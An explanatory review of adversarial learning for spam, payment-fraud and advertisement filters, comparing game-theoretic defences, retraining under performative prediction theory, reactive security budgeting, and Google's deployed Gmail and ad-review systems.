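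The parameter s, which sets how strongly spammers are discouraged from altering messages, is central to the adversary model but was hard to set. A developer would naturally tune it on the newest labelled mail, which should be most like the mail to come. When Brückner and colleagues tried this, s had almost no effect on performance on the newer mail they had held back, although the two players' penalties together had a much stronger effect on the test mail. They concluded that s is difficult to estimate without labelled mail from the future or outside knowledge of the spammers, so they fixed it at 8 for one method and 2 for the other instead of estimating it from spammers' behaviour.

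Computing the equilibrium took up to 150 times as long as training the ordinary filter, but the experiment did not include an ordinary filter retrained on newer mail. Every filter learned only once, from the oldest mail, so by the end of the test the filters for the provider's mail were relying on examples more than two years old. A developer could have labelled 400 new messages after each period and retrained the ordinary filter. Where the difference in computing time was 150-fold, all 20 rounds of training would have taken less than a seventh of the time needed to compute one equilibrium filter.

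Labelling 8,000 messages per collection takes substantial work, and a developer who can't do it has good reason to want a filter that stays accurate longer without retraining. The equilibrium filter might also have improved with retraining and kept its lead, but the experiment compares only two ways of training a filter once, without updating it afterwards.

### Attackers who ignore the equilibrium

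Rota Bulò, Biggio and colleagues (2016), in *Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning*, asked what happens when the attacker doesn't play the expected strategy. In their version of the game, each player chooses a probability distribution instead of a single move, so the learner prepares for a range of possible alterations and the attacker faces a range of possible classifier weights. Each player's loss is averaged over both distributions. Hiding the exact classifier should force the attacker to make more changes for the same chance of success.

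Rota Bulò and colleagues tested each classifier against an attacker that knows the trained classifier perfectly and ignores the costs in the game. For spam, the attacker finds the words with the greatest weights and adds or removes as many as its limit allows. The researchers raised this limit step by step and recorded the share of attacks each classifier caught while wrongly blocking 1% of legitimate inputs. They drew the training mail from the first 5,000 messages of TREC 2007 and the test mail from the next 5,000.

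Without an attack, all four classifiers caught a similarly high share of the spam. As the attack grew stronger, the randomised Nash SVM and the worst-case SVM caught more of it than the ordinary SVM did, but the plain Nash SVM did not. Rota Bulò and colleagues found that the two more robust filters spread their weight more evenly over the words, so an attacker had to change more words to lower the score by the same amount.

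The same two methods performed best under attack on malicious PDF files, where the attacker could add objects but not remove any, though they were slightly worse than the others without an attack. The plain Nash SVM did beat the ordinary SVM on handwritten digits, which have no real attackers.

The two sets of spam experiments rank the filters in nearly opposite orders. The plain Nash SVM won easily on years of recorded mail but gained nothing against an attacker with full knowledge, while the worst-case SVM lost on the recorded mail but did well against that attacker. Both results make sense if each filter works best against the kind of change it assumes. A developer choosing between them needs to know which kind to expect, and Brückner and colleagues' failure to estimate s suggests that this is hard to learn from past mail.

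Rota Bulò and colleagues chose each method's settings to maximise its average detection over all attack strengths on a separate validation set. This gave every method some help with the unexpected attack, which departed from the game's equations but was already accounted for in the tuning. A developer facing an unknown attacker would have no such set to tune on.

They also questioned the value of a unique equilibrium. Meeting the condition for uniqueness usually means raising r or s, which either restrains the filter or weakens the attacker it trains against. This can loosen the boundary around legitimate mail and reduce protection. They used the standard SVM in their game without the guarantee of a unique equilibrium, and still got the more robust filter. As in the 2012 experiments, the ordinary SVM was never retrained on altered messages, so it is also unclear here how much of the gain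 prompt retraining would have matched.

### Fraud, where labels arrive late

Payment fraud may suit an adversary model better than spam does, because anticipating attacks is more useful when labels take longer to arrive. A reader can recognise most spam at a glance, but a bank often learns of a fraudulent payment only when a customer complains, and it may never learn whether a payment it blocked was legitimate. Dhama (2026), in *The Fundamental Limits of Fraud Detection in Card Payment Networks*, argues that such missing labels and poor reporting by card issuers can matter more than the complexity of the model.

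Zeager and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Learning in Credit Card Fraud Detection*, had a simulated fraudster pick the strategy that most often got past a logistic regression model, then updated the model on the assumption that real fraudsters would pick it too. Over several rounds, its ranking of transactions improved relative to a static model. This comparison does not show whether the gain came from anticipating fraudsters or simply from updating the model. A follow-up by Cody, Adams and Beling (2018) included the cost of each retraining, which accuracy scores leave out.

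*ProFraudGuard* (Singh, Kumar and Nagarajan, 2026) describes a more elaborate simulated fraudster, built by Amazon researchers to generate fake business registrations. When somebody opens an account, the company has less than a second to decide, based on little more than a business name and an email address. A small language model scores each registration, after training on fraudulent examples that a larger model generates offline.

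The larger model, called the generator, is rewarded for invented registrations that receive low risk scores, differ from past registrations and have a valid format. A penalty discourages it from getting low scores by copying legitimate customers. In each round, the detector learns to catch the current inventions, and the generator then adapts to the new detector. Singh and colleagues ran six rounds.

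They compared three detectors on about 18,000 investigator-labelled registrations from a later month. The main measure was the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises the share of alarms that are correct as the detector catches more of the fraud. A perfect score is 1.

| Detector | Additional training data | Area under curve | Correct among the riskiest 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static | None | 0.47 | 86% |
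| Fixed synthetic attacks | About 50,000 invented registrations and three months of newer real ones | 0.38 | 83% |
| Co-trained generator | Inventions from the adapting generator and newer real registrations | 0.59 | 91% |

The second row shows that training on simulated attacks can make a detector worse. An off-the-shelf language model with a fixed prompt produced repetitive, badly formatted examples, and the detector trained on them did worse than one that had seen none. When the language model received feedback from the detector and rewards for novelty and format, training on its examples improved the detector.

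Both updated detectors also received newer real registrations, which the static one did not, so part of the rise from 0.47 to 0.59 may come from fresher data. The comparison between the two updated detectors is better evidence for the generator, but it shows only that training on good simulated attacks works better than training on bad ones. Singh and colleagues didn't retrain an ordinary detector on the newer labelled registrations alone, which would have shown whether adding simulated attacks helps at all.

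The live benefit of co-training also looks smaller than the headline figure. Singh and colleagues report that the system uncovered 21.51% more fraud that had evaded earlier defences. Over the week they examined, the static detector accounted for 18.46 points of that increase and co-training added 3.05. They also proved that the training procedure converges, meaning that it approaches a point where small adjustments no longer improve the detector's training objective. The proof applies to training against the generator, and real fraudsters may try attacks that the generator never produced.

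### Making fraud expensive

*Robust Fraud Transaction Detection* (Tan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that a black-market account about six months old costs around $42 and a new one about $21, so a fraudster who wants to look like an established customer has to spend more. The paper's system, GAMER, exploits this by using each feature only some of the time, so the extra money may be wasted.

For feature i, faking costs the fraudster Cᵢ whether or not the detector looks at it. It brings in an additional ΔUᵢ only if the detector does look. If the detector uses the feature with probability pᵢ, the expected gain from faking is pᵢΔUᵢ, and the fraudster stops caring either way when this equals the cost. The equilibrium probability is therefore

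pᵢ = min(1, Cᵢ / ΔUᵢ)

Suppose faking a feature costs $20 and adds $50 to the profit when the detector checks it. The detector should then use that feature 40% of the time. It can safely use a feature all the time if faking it costs more than it adds to the profit. The formula treats each feature as a separate game and assumes that experts know the costs and profits precisely.

GAMER combines an ordinary model that uses every feature with a second model that trains and runs with features randomly hidden at these rates. When their scores differ by more than a threshold, GAMER treats the difference as a sign of faking. It then follows the second model, unless the ordinary one has already flagged the transaction. In all other cases it follows the ordinary model.

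In simulations on public data, Tan and colleagues first gave GAMER the fraudster's exact costs, then introduced errors of up to 300%, which lowered F1 by only 6.5% on average. They also tested attackers who ignore costs and just search for inputs that the model misclassifies. One such attack cut an ordinary model's F1 from 0.83 to 0.03 and GAMER's from 0.80 to 0.64. The best adversarially trained model scored 0.47 under the same attack.

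GAMER did help against attackers who didn't behave as it assumed. Tan and colleagues' explanation doesn't depend on the attacker's goals. As the number of features grows, a fixed amount of training data covers a rapidly shrinking share of the possible inputs, so a model that uses fewer features at a time leaves fewer unfamiliar inputs to exploit. Hiding half the features at random would have some of this effect too. Against a cost-aware fraudster, GAMER's F1 was up to 16% higher than that of random hiding, which indicates how much the economic reasoning adds.

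The most valuable test used real transactions from a large online payment company. Tan and colleagues trained GAMER on data from October and November 2022 and tested it on data from the following two months. In January 2023, fraudsters found weaknesses in the company's detector and faked transactions to exploit them, which doubled the company's loss rate that month. The test data therefore included a real adversarial response, but to the detector then in use rather than to GAMER.

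Experts sorted the features into three groups by how hard they were to fake, and GAMER used them 90%, 85% and 65% of the time. With LightGBM, a widely used method based on decision trees, GAMER raised F1 from the ordinary model's 0.534 to 0.666. With a neural network, F1 rose from 0.550 to 0.683, also a gain of about 24%. The 67.5% figure in the paper's abstract comes from a day-by-day comparison with GAMER's own ordinary component.

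Gains were smaller in AUC, the chance that a random fraudulent transaction scores higher than a random legitimate one. AUC doesn't depend on the threshold the developer sets for flagging transactions, and with LightGBM it rose from 0.780 to 0.808. GAMER flags everything its ordinary model flags and some other transactions, so part of the F1 gain could come from flagging more. A developer can also flag more by lowering the ordinary model's threshold.

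The ordinary models in this comparison were trained only through November and were not retrained on the January attacks. The labels came from customer complaints, so by the middle of January the company may have had many examples of the new fraud. When Herzog and colleagues added disguised apps to monthly updates, most of the disguises stopped working. Refitting a LightGBM model each week on the latest complaints would have shown how much of GAMER's advantage lasted beyond the first days of the attack, and how much of the month's loss came in those days.

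The company put GAMER into service, which gave Tan and colleagues evidence that recorded data can't provide. They report that the estimated cost to fraudsters rose by about 20% and that daily attack attempts fell by 10% to 20%. There was no control group, so the fall in attempts could have had other causes. Regulatory data also showed attackers moving to other payment platforms, so part of the company's gain came at its competitors' expense.

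## What retraining can guarantee

The experiments with game-based learners mostly left out the obvious rival, an ordinary learner retrained on new attacks. An argument from 2004 would excuse the omission. Dalvi and colleagues concluded from their observation about drift learners that such learners cannot simply solve adversarial problems. Applied to retraining, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

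1. After deployment, the data depend on the classifier, because attackers respond to what it blocks.
2. Methods for handling drift, including retraining on recent data, take no account of that dependence.
3. Retraining therefore fails, and the developer has to model the attacker.

The claim that the data depend on the classifier is hard to dispute. The fraudsters who exploited a payment company's detector in January 2023 were responding to that detector. But much of the change in any inbox or payment stream would have happened regardless of the classifier, which helps retraining.

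The claim about drift methods was accurate in 2004. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues still found in *Performative Prediction* (2020) that research on drift recommended retraining without analysing where it leads in the long run. Researchers have since started to design for drift that a model itself causes. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) cites a 2025 classifier built to resist this "performative drift".

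Data collected after deployment contain the attackers' response, so a learner can adjust to that response without modelling who is responding or why. A developer who retrains every month can see how real attackers respond to each new version. Whether the adjustments produce a good classifier depends on how strongly the attackers respond and on what the developer does with older data.

### A model that changes its own data

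Perdomo and colleagues call a prediction performative if it influences what it predicts. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. People changing their inputs to get past a classifier is a special case.

The central device is the distribution map D. For a model with parameters θ, D(θ) is the distribution of inputs and labels that results from deploying that model. The developer doesn't know D, but can deploy a model and see what arrives. Retraining then follows a simple rule, where ℓ(z; θ) is the loss of model θ on a data point z:

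θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over data from D(θₜ)

A stable point θ_S is a model that retraining leaves unchanged. An optimal point θ_O has the lowest loss when each candidate model is evaluated on the data that it would produce. Retraining evaluates every candidate on the data that the current model produced, so it never makes that comparison.

Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, relate stable points to Nash equilibria and optimal points to Stackelberg equilibria, in which one player commits to a move while anticipating the other's reply. Brückner and colleagues compute a filter in advance from a game that assumes how spammers respond. So if spammers did respond that way, retraining, if it settled, would end at the same kind of filter.

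Retraining settles if the data do not respond too strongly. Perdomo and colleagues measure the response by the sensitivity L of the distribution map:

W(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ L ‖θ − θ′‖

W is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance data points must move to turn one distribution into the other. With a sensitivity of 0.5, changing the parameters by one unit moves the data by at most half a unit on average.

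The loss has to meet two conditions as well. It must be strongly convex, which means that it curves upwards everywhere by at least some amount γ and so has one clear minimum. It must also be smooth, which means that its slope changes by at most β for each unit of change in the parameters or the data. The theorem is that if

L < γ / β

then retraining converges to a single stable point from any start, and each round multiplies the remaining distance by at most Lβ/γ. Suppose two models differ by one unit. Their data differ by at most L, which tilts the loss by at most Lβ, and the curvature keeps the minimum from moving more than Lβ/γ in response. If that number is below 1, differences shrink with every round.

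Brückner and colleagues' condition for a unique equilibrium has much the same form. Their penalty on large weights adds curvature, and their penalty on altering messages limits how far the data move.

Perdomo and colleagues also proved that retraining can fail if any one of the conditions is missing. For example, if the loss is a straight line instead of a curve, the best parameter always lies at one end of its permitted range, so even a tiny response in the data can make retraining switch between the two ends forever. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, reports no guarantee of convergence outside the conditions. Retraining may still converge for a particular population of attackers.

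A further result limits how bad the stable point can be. If M is the fastest rate at which the loss changes with the data, then

‖θ_O − θ_S‖ ≤ 2ML / γ

The weaker the response to a classifier, the less its developer gains by anticipating that response. Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining in a simulation of a lender, using real credit data. The simulated applicants changed features such as their number of open credit lines in proportion to the classifier's weights. Retraining settled within a few rounds when this response was weak and diverged when it was strong. Because the response was programmed, the simulation illustrates the theorem but doesn't measure how strongly real people respond.

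### One weight, three responses

A single number is enough to show how retraining can settle, settle in the wrong place, or never settle. Let θ be the weight that a fraud detector gives to some warning sign, and let z be how strongly the sign points to fraud in the current data. The loss is

ℓ(z; θ) = θ²/2 − zθ

The second part rewards putting weight on an informative sign, and the first discourages large weights. If the average of z were fixed, the best weight would equal it. But the average responds to the detector:

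average z = 1 + bθ

A positive b means that using the sign makes it more informative, as might happen if investigators look harder at the accounts it flags. A negative b means evasion, in which fraudsters avoid the sign once the detector relies on it.

Retraining sets the new weight to the latest average, so θₜ₊₁ = 1 + bθₜ, and the stable point is 1/(1 − b). To find the optimal point, the developer has to put the response into the loss before minimising it. The loss becomes (1/2 − b)θ² − θ, which is lowest at 1/(1 − 2b) if b is below 1/2.

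| b | Retraining from 0 | Stable point (loss) | Optimal point (loss) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1, 1.25, 1.3125, … | 1.333 (−0.889) | 2 (−1) |
| −0.5 | 1, 0.5, 0.75, 0.625, … | 0.667 (−0.222) | 0.5 (−0.25) |
| −1 | 1, 0, 1, 0, … | 0.5 (−0.125) | 0.333 (−0.167) |

Lower losses are better. In this example, γ and β are both 1 and the sensitivity is the absolute value of b, so the theorem covers the first two rows. With b = 0.25, retraining converges to a weight of 1.333, although a weight of 2 would do better. If weights lie between 0 and 2, M is 2 and the bound allows these two weights to be up to 1 apart. They are actually 0.667 apart.

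In the middle row, where evasion is mild, retraining settles again, but on a weight that is too high. A developer who anticipated the fraudsters would rely less on a sign they can avoid, much as GAMER uses easily faked features less often. Anticipating them lowers the loss only slightly here, from −0.222 to −0.25.

With b = −1, a stable point exists but retraining from 0 never reaches it. When the detector gives the sign full weight, fraudsters stop showing it, so the newest data make the sign look worthless. The retrained detector drops it, fraudsters stop avoiding the sign, and the next round of data makes it look valuable again. The average loss over this cycle is 0.25, far worse than at the stable point. Dalvi and colleagues' repeated spam game swung between two values in a similar way.

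How bad a stable point is also depends on the loss function. If every data point equals the average and the loss is the squared error (z − θ)²/2, retraining takes the same steps, but the stable point has zero error and is therefore optimal. The stable point in the table is worse than the optimum because the loss there also depends on how informative the sign remains, which the detector affects.

### Keeping the old attacks

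The cycle occurs because each retraining discards the older data. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) proves that no better general guarantee is possible for retraining on the newest data alone. It also shows that training on an equal mix of the last two rounds raises the limit on the strength of the response from 1 to about 1.155, under a slightly different measure of sensitivity. This small increase is enough to stop the cycle in the last row of the table. With b = −1, the weights become 0, 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.625, 0.5625 and settle towards 0.5.

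A larger difficulty is that the original theorem requires the data to change gradually as the model changes. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which all the data lie at 1 while θ is below one half and jump to 0 once it is above. No stable point exists, and retraining on the newest data makes θ move back and forth forever. In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) call the usual restrictions on how people respond to a model "patently false in practice", because people often act when a score crosses a threshold. Their examples come from medicine, education and online search, but attackers can respond just as abruptly. Dalvi and colleagues' spammer either disguises a message fully or leaves it alone, so a small change in the filter can make the spammer adopt or abandon a whole tactic.

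The most general result so far needs no assumption about the response at all. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, have the developer retrain on all the data collected since the beginning, then choose at random among the models produced along the way. The measure of success is regret, the difference between the loss the developer actually suffered and the loss that the best single model would have had on the same data. For a strongly convex loss, the average regret after T rounds is at most

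(G² / 2γ) × (log T + 1) / T

where G is the steepest slope of the loss. The second factor is about 0.13 after 36 rounds and 0.019 after 360. In the example with the jump, the weight settles at one half, which is also optimal. With b = −1 in the worked example, it goes from 0 to 1 to 0.5 and stays there.

The defender chooses at random, as in Dritsoula and colleagues' equilibrium, but the guarantee for the random mixture assumes that the data depend on the particular model drawn. A spammer who has to write a message before knowing which filter will check it responds to the mixture instead. A companion theorem fits security better because it covers models deployed one after another, with data that may depend in any way on every model so far. It therefore allows for attackers who remember old filters, save a trick for later or react with a delay. The 2020 theory, by contrast, assumes that deploying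 the same model twice brings the same data both times, which is false of an attacker who has learned something in between.

Dropping every assumption weakens the guarantee. Low regret means that no single fixed model would have done better on the data that arrived, but it doesn't account for the different data another model might have brought about. Farina and Perdomo acknowledge that in the worst cases a stable solution has the highest possible loss on the data it brings about. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves a similar result about calibration, showing that a model's predictions can agree with the outcomes they cause, even within finely divided groups, while the model performs as badly as any could. A classifier can therefore fit its data well and no longer change, yet still leave its developer in a poor position against attackers.

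The training sample may also respond to a model differently from the wider population. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) show that the worst case occurs when the population goes against the model's predictions while the sample appears to confirm them. The Android attacker who kept disguised apps away from the analysts created a version of this case. All these theorems also assume the labels are correct, which attackers can exploit by supplying false ones.

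### Measuring the response

The size of the response is not entirely out of the developer's hands. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, assumes that what the model predicts has a part that doesn't depend on the model, such as the 1 in 1 + bθ. Adding a penalty on large predictions, with strength δ, changes the retraining rule in the worked example to

θₜ₊₁ = (1 + bθₜ) / (1 + δ)

This converges whenever the size of b is less than 1 + δ, so a large enough penalty makes retraining converge for any response of this kind. With b = −1 and a penalty of 1, the weights run 0, 0.5, 0.25, 0.375 and approach one third, which is the optimal point. In this example, a penalty equal to the size of b always leads retraining to the optimum against evasion.

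The developer needs to know b to choose that penalty, and Hardt shows how to get it from two rounds of retraining. Without a penalty, each change in the weight is b times the previous change. If the weight goes from 0 to 1 and then to 0.5, the second change is −0.5 times the first, so b is −0.5. In effect, b is a very simple model of the adversary that measures how strongly the data move when the classifier changes, but leaves out what attackers want and the money or effort their tricks take.

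The shortcut depends on a response that is proportional to the model's output and stays the same from round to round. Hardt notes that if the response or the underlying signal changes in the meantime, the ratio no longer isolates b. Anagnostides and colleagues warn that a heavy penalty can remove the meaningful equilibria. In the worked example, a penalty of 9 with b = −1 leaves a weight of only 0.09. Retraining settles in that case because the detector has almost stopped using the sign.

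Inputs that ignore the classifier have a steadying effect of their own. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, mix data that respond to the model with data that change for outside reasons. If the outside share never falls below a, the condition for retraining loosens to

L < γ / ((1 − a) β)

Here L describes only the part of the data that responds to the detector. If 80% of the traffic comes from legitimate users who ignore the detector, attackers can respond five times as strongly before the guarantee stops holding. If half of the data in the b = −1 example stayed at an average of 1 whatever the detector did, the effective b would be −0.5 and the cycle would stop.

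Outside drift also hurts performance because it moves the stable point, and Lee and Zrnic's bound on the accumulated loss grows with the total distance that point travels. They conclude that retraining on the most recent data works under mild drift and fails when the shifts are unpredictable. This is in tension with the advice to keep all the old data. Old attacks reduce the swings that the classifier causes, but old legitimate mail misleads a filter when ordinary language has changed.

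### How many rounds it takes

A developer may not deploy enough models for the guarantees to become useful. Farina and Perdomo point out that a large social media platform with hundreds of thousands of new data points a day might deploy a new model only a few dozen times a year. Their method in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops* is therefore designed to need few deployments. It finds a stable mixture to within an error ε after roughly d log(1/ε) deployments, where d is the number of parameters. They proved that for very small errors no method can do much better in the worst case.

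For a filter with 290,000 weights, the number of features in the Hotmail filters, that means hundreds of thousands of releases. The bound for retraining on all past data doesn't explicitly depend on the number of parameters, so a developer content with moderate accuracy may need far fewer releases. In the original theory, the number of samples required in each round also grows exponentially with the number of measurements per data point, which makes it useless as a practical estimate for text.

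None of this favours solving the game in advance. Anagnostides and colleagues proved that once the response is even slightly stronger than the original limit, finding a single stable model is in general as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in an arbitrary game, which researchers expect has no efficient method. This holds even when the loss is quadratic and the response is a straight-line function of the model, as in the worked example but with many weights instead of one. Finding the optimal classifier against people who alter their inputs is also hard in general, and Anagnostides and colleagues showed that it can be hard even to find a classifier that can't be improved by changing a single label. A developer who models the attacker can avoid these results only by restricting the game, as Brückner and colleagues did.

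### Moving the budget to where the attacks are

*A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2009) uses the mathematics of regret to compare reacting to attacks with planning ahead. It considers a company's security chief whose fixed budget cannot cover every weakness. A proactive chief examines the whole system and commits to a defence, while a reactive one knows only about the attacks that have happened.

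They represent the company as an attack graph. Each point in the graph is a state of the system, such as "the attacker controls the web server", and each edge is a step that an attacker can take from one state to another. An attack is a path from a starting point, and it earns the attacker the rewards of all the points it visits. If d(e) is the budget spent on edge e and w(e) is its attack surface, meaning how hard it is to defend, then

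cost of an attack = Σ d(e) / w(e), over the edges on its path

return on attack = total reward / total cost

The security chief tries to keep attackers' return low enough that they turn to other activities. In one of Barth and colleagues' examples, a web server leads to a more valuable database that is easier to defend. Splitting the budget equally between the two holds the attacker's return to 1. Spending everything on the web server raises it to 5, because the attacker can go on to the database at no extra cost. Spending everything on the database lets the attacker take the web server at no cost, so the return is unlimited.

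In each round the chief sets the budget, the attacker sees it and chooses a path, and the chief then learns which edges the attacker used. The reactive chief divides the budget in proportion to a weight for each edge seen so far:

weight of e = m^(number of attacks on e / w(e))

Every attack on an edge multiplies its weight, and unattacked edges lose budget to it. The base of this multiplier, m, is slightly above 1 and falls as experience accumulates. Suppose attackers can enter through two edges, each with an attack surface of 1, and have used one 60 times and the other 39 times. The base is then about 1.12, and the first edge gets about 91% of the budget. Retraining only on the newest data is like a security chief moving the whole budget to the most recently attacked edge. An attacker who alternated between the two edges would always attack an undefended one.

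Barth and colleagues proved that this rule does nearly as well as the best fixed defence. After enough rounds, the attacker's return against the reactive chief is at most 1 + ε times the return against any fixed allocation, for any margin ε above zero. This holds even if the attacker knows the allocation exactly, and it doesn't require the attacker to be rational. The number of rounds needed grows with 1/ε². With 1,000 edges and entry points whose attack surfaces add up to 1, the theorem guarantees a margin of 10% after about 71,000 attacks and 5% after about 257,000. If all 1,000 edges have an attack surface of 1, a similar bound on the attacker's average profit is more than the whole budget after 10 attacks and less than 7% of it after 1,000. These are worst-case figures, but they also proved that no reactive rule can improve on the 1/ε² growth for small margins.

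The reactive chief can also do much better than a planner who is wrong about the attacker. Suppose one of 20 equally accessible servers holds something valuable. A planner who doesn't know which one would naturally split the budget equally, giving the attacker 20 times the return they would get if the whole budget protected the right server. The reactive chief finds that server by watching where attackers go. Even a planner who knows all the rewards can fail by assuming that attackers maximise profit when they maximise return, because the best defence against the first kind of attacker may leave an edge open to the second.

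The theorem compares the reactive chief with a fixed defence, judged on the attacks the chief actually faced. The best plan for the worst case is one such defence. It limits the attacker's return to a certain level whatever path the attacker chooses, so the return against the reactive chief also stays within a factor of 1 + ε of that level. But a planner who updates the adversary model as new evidence arrives is harder to match than any fixed defence, and Barth and colleagues extend the result only to planners who reallocate a set number of times.

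### Cases that break the conditions

The theorem is about averages over many attacks, so it applies only if the company survives them. Barth and colleagues exclude catastrophic attacks because there is no "next round" in which to use the lesson. A hospital that loses its patient records in a single theft can protect later records better, but it cannot make the stolen ones private again. Spam is at the other extreme, since one delivered message does little harm and the next attack arrives within seconds.

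The chief must also be able to move the budget freely. Barth and colleagues imagine staff who can easily switch from firewall rules to database access. Image spam did not meet this condition, because developers could not reuse their work on word lists to read pictures.

The defender has to see each attack before next allocating budget. Payment fraud breaks this condition because its labels arrive late, and the Android attacker broke it by avoiding selection for labelling. In the graph, an undetected attack adds no weight to its edge, so the reactive rule gradually moves budget away from the edge the attacker is using.

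The attacker's cost has to rise in proportion to what the security chief spends. Barth and colleagues concede that a software patch doesn't work this way, since it gives no protection until it is finished and then closes the hole. They argue that many such steps approximate a gradual rise across a whole company. Spam filters also break the condition. Lowd and Meek's spammer needed one long search to find a word list, but could then reuse it with almost no effort. The graph cannot represent this drop in effort.

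Even where all four conditions hold, the result applies to classifiers only by analogy. A developer can treat analysts' hours or labelled examples as the budget and families of attacks as the edges, but a classifier's weights do not behave like money spent on separate edges. Giving more weight to a suspicious word also blocks legitimate messages that contain it, whereas Barth and colleagues' model has no legitimate users and so no false positives. Farina and Perdomo's theorem applies to classifiers more directly because its loss can count both false positives and missed attacks, though it too compares the developer with a fixed model on the same data.

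Neither guarantee helps much against attackers who never repeat themselves. If every attack in the graph uses a new edge, the reactive chief has spent nothing to defend it, and the attacker gets through at no cost. The theorem still holds, because a fixed defence would have to spread its budget so thinly across all the edges that it would hardly do better. Doing better against these attackers requires a defence in which stopping one attack also makes the next one harder. In the graph, money spent on one edge raises the cost of attacking that edge only. The constrained Android detector does have this property. It resists padding that nobody has tried yet, because its developers made a correct assumption about what attackers would change.

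## People, features and speed in deployed spam and advertising filters

Barth and colleagues' security chief sees each attack, knows exactly what it hit and can move the budget at once. A company that filters millions of messages a day has to build those abilities. Google described how it did so for Gmail in 2007 and for advertisements in 2011, and neither description includes training against a model of the attacker. The two systems are the best practical evidence for ordinary learners, because they worked at full scale against people trying to beat those specific systems.

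### Gmail in 2007

*The War Against Spam*, by Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, describes several overlapping layers in Gmail's spam filter. One layer tracks the reputation of every source of mail, such as a domain or a server's internet address. Gmail counts how much spam and legitimate mail each source sends, based on its own classifications and users' clicks on "Report Spam" and "Not Spam". It immediately labels mail from sources with a very low reputation as spam. Reputations can change very quickly, so a server that starts sending spam can lose its good reputation without any change to the rest of the filter.

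Another layer consists of rules that a learning algorithm infers from labelled mail. The features might include every short sequence of words or characters in many languages. Even a modest email service may have millions of training messages and almost as many features. Engineers still invent the features, but the algorithm determines how to combine them and how much weight to give each one.

Spammers changed some tactics slowly and others quickly. Google was an early adopter of SPF and DKIM, two standards that help a receiving service check whether a message comes from the domain it names. Spammers gradually switched to sending from accounts at reputable free services, whose mail passes both checks, and got people to solve the puzzles meant to stop programs from opening accounts. But a phishing campaign against one bank's customers could change its source and wording every hour. Taylor and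 colleagues compare such a campaign to a game of moves and counter-moves, but their remedy is a learner that adapts quickly to a few examples.

Those examples come from users, many of whom rarely report anything. Suppose 1,000 copies of a new spam message reach inboxes and 200 recipients report it. If the developer treats every unreported message as legitimate, the training data will contain 800 copies labelled legitimate and 200 labelled spam, and retraining will teach the filter to deliver the message. False positives are even harder to detect because many users rarely open the spam folder. Gmail's engineers used rules of thumb to choose training messages and recommended methods that also learn from unlabelled mail. Spammers can make the labels less accurate by filing false reports.

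Google's engineers used an adversary model when designing the product, though not when training the filter. Sorting the spam folder by score would encourage users to find wrongly blocked mail, but Taylor and colleagues warn that it would also help spammers who test their messages. Lowd and Meek's spammer learned only whether a message got through, whereas a ranking would show which changes had helped.

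Taylor and colleagues give no error rates. They say Gmail catches the vast majority of spam and that responding quickly to new campaigns remains a particular challenge.

### Expert judgement on advertisements

Google's advertising filter has to find advertisements for counterfeit goods, phishing pages and malware among a far larger number of honest ones. Sculley, Otey and colleagues (2011) explain in *Detecting Adversarial Advertisements in the Wild* that missing a bad advertisement and blocking an honest one are both such serious mistakes that the system decides automatically only when its models' confidence is high. Trained experts review a selection of the rest.

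The most effective models were linear classifiers, each separating one kind of bad advertisement from good ones. For the harder categories, a broad model first filtered out the obviously good advertisements, and specialised models classified the rest. The features came from the text, layout and links of the advertised page and the history of the advertiser's account. Some allowed inexact matching to catch altered spellings such as "v.ia.g.ra", and engineers designed others by hand for particular policies.

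Google had limited expert time, and cheap crowd workers had produced labels too poor to use. The experts had to settle hard cases, supply training data, spot new tricks, check widely seen advertisements and provide unbiased estimates of the error rate. Google sorted the advertisements in each language into new ones, recently blocked ones and the rest, then divided each group into bins by the estimated probability that an advertisement was bad. The middle bins were useful for training, and new advertisements in the high bins were likely to be attacks that the system had not yet blocked. Experts also reviewed a few advertisements from every bin, so an attacker who kept an advertisement in a low bin still risked review. Herzog and colleagues' Android attacker, by contrast, could hide from analysts who labelled only the most uncertain apps.

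Within each bin, a program divided every advertisement's number of views by a random number between 0 and 1 and picked the advertisements with the highest results. If the cut-off is 50,000, an advertisement with 1,000 views has a 2% chance of selection. A selected advertisement like this counts as 50,000 views in the error estimates, so the estimates are right on average. Compared with drawing a separate sample for each purpose, the whole scheme increased the experts' effective impact by 50% and cut the wait for unbiased error estimates to about a tenth.

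Experts could also write rules by hand and have them running within minutes of discovering a new attack. The rules could not adapt, so Google monitored them and removed any that stopped working. Hand-written rules accounted for less than 4% of the system's overall impact. When a new type of attack needed a trained model, a few dozen labelled examples were often enough if the current model classified them with low confidence.

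Retraining spreads any mistakes in the experts' labels, so Google checked their work. Senior experts regularly re-rated a sample of junior experts' decisions, and an independent group of senior experts checked the results. Google also ran large surveys of ordinary people to see whether they shared the experts' view of what was harmful, and found strong agreement.

Sculley and colleagues knew Dalvi and colleagues' work but wrote that "accurately modeling motivated adversaries is problematic in real-world settings". They believed that human review would limit attackers who probed the system in the way Lowd and Meek's spammer did. They tested neither claim, and they rescaled their published accuracy curves to protect sensitive data. Their account is good evidence that a large filter can run on ordinary learners when they have good features and expert labels. It is unknown whether an adversary-aware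 learner would have done better with the same features and labels.

### The advertising filter in 2025

Google's *Gemini is stopping harmful ads before people ever see them* (2026) describes how the company now uses its Gemini language models to filter advertisements. Google says that its earlier systems relied on keywords, while the new models are better at recognising an advertiser's intent. The new models also use account age, behaviour and patterns across campaigns. By the end of 2025, Google was reviewing most advertisements in one common search format instantly and blocking harmful ones at submission. Gemini also helped staff act on more than four times as many user reports as in 2024, leaving experts more time for difficult judgements.

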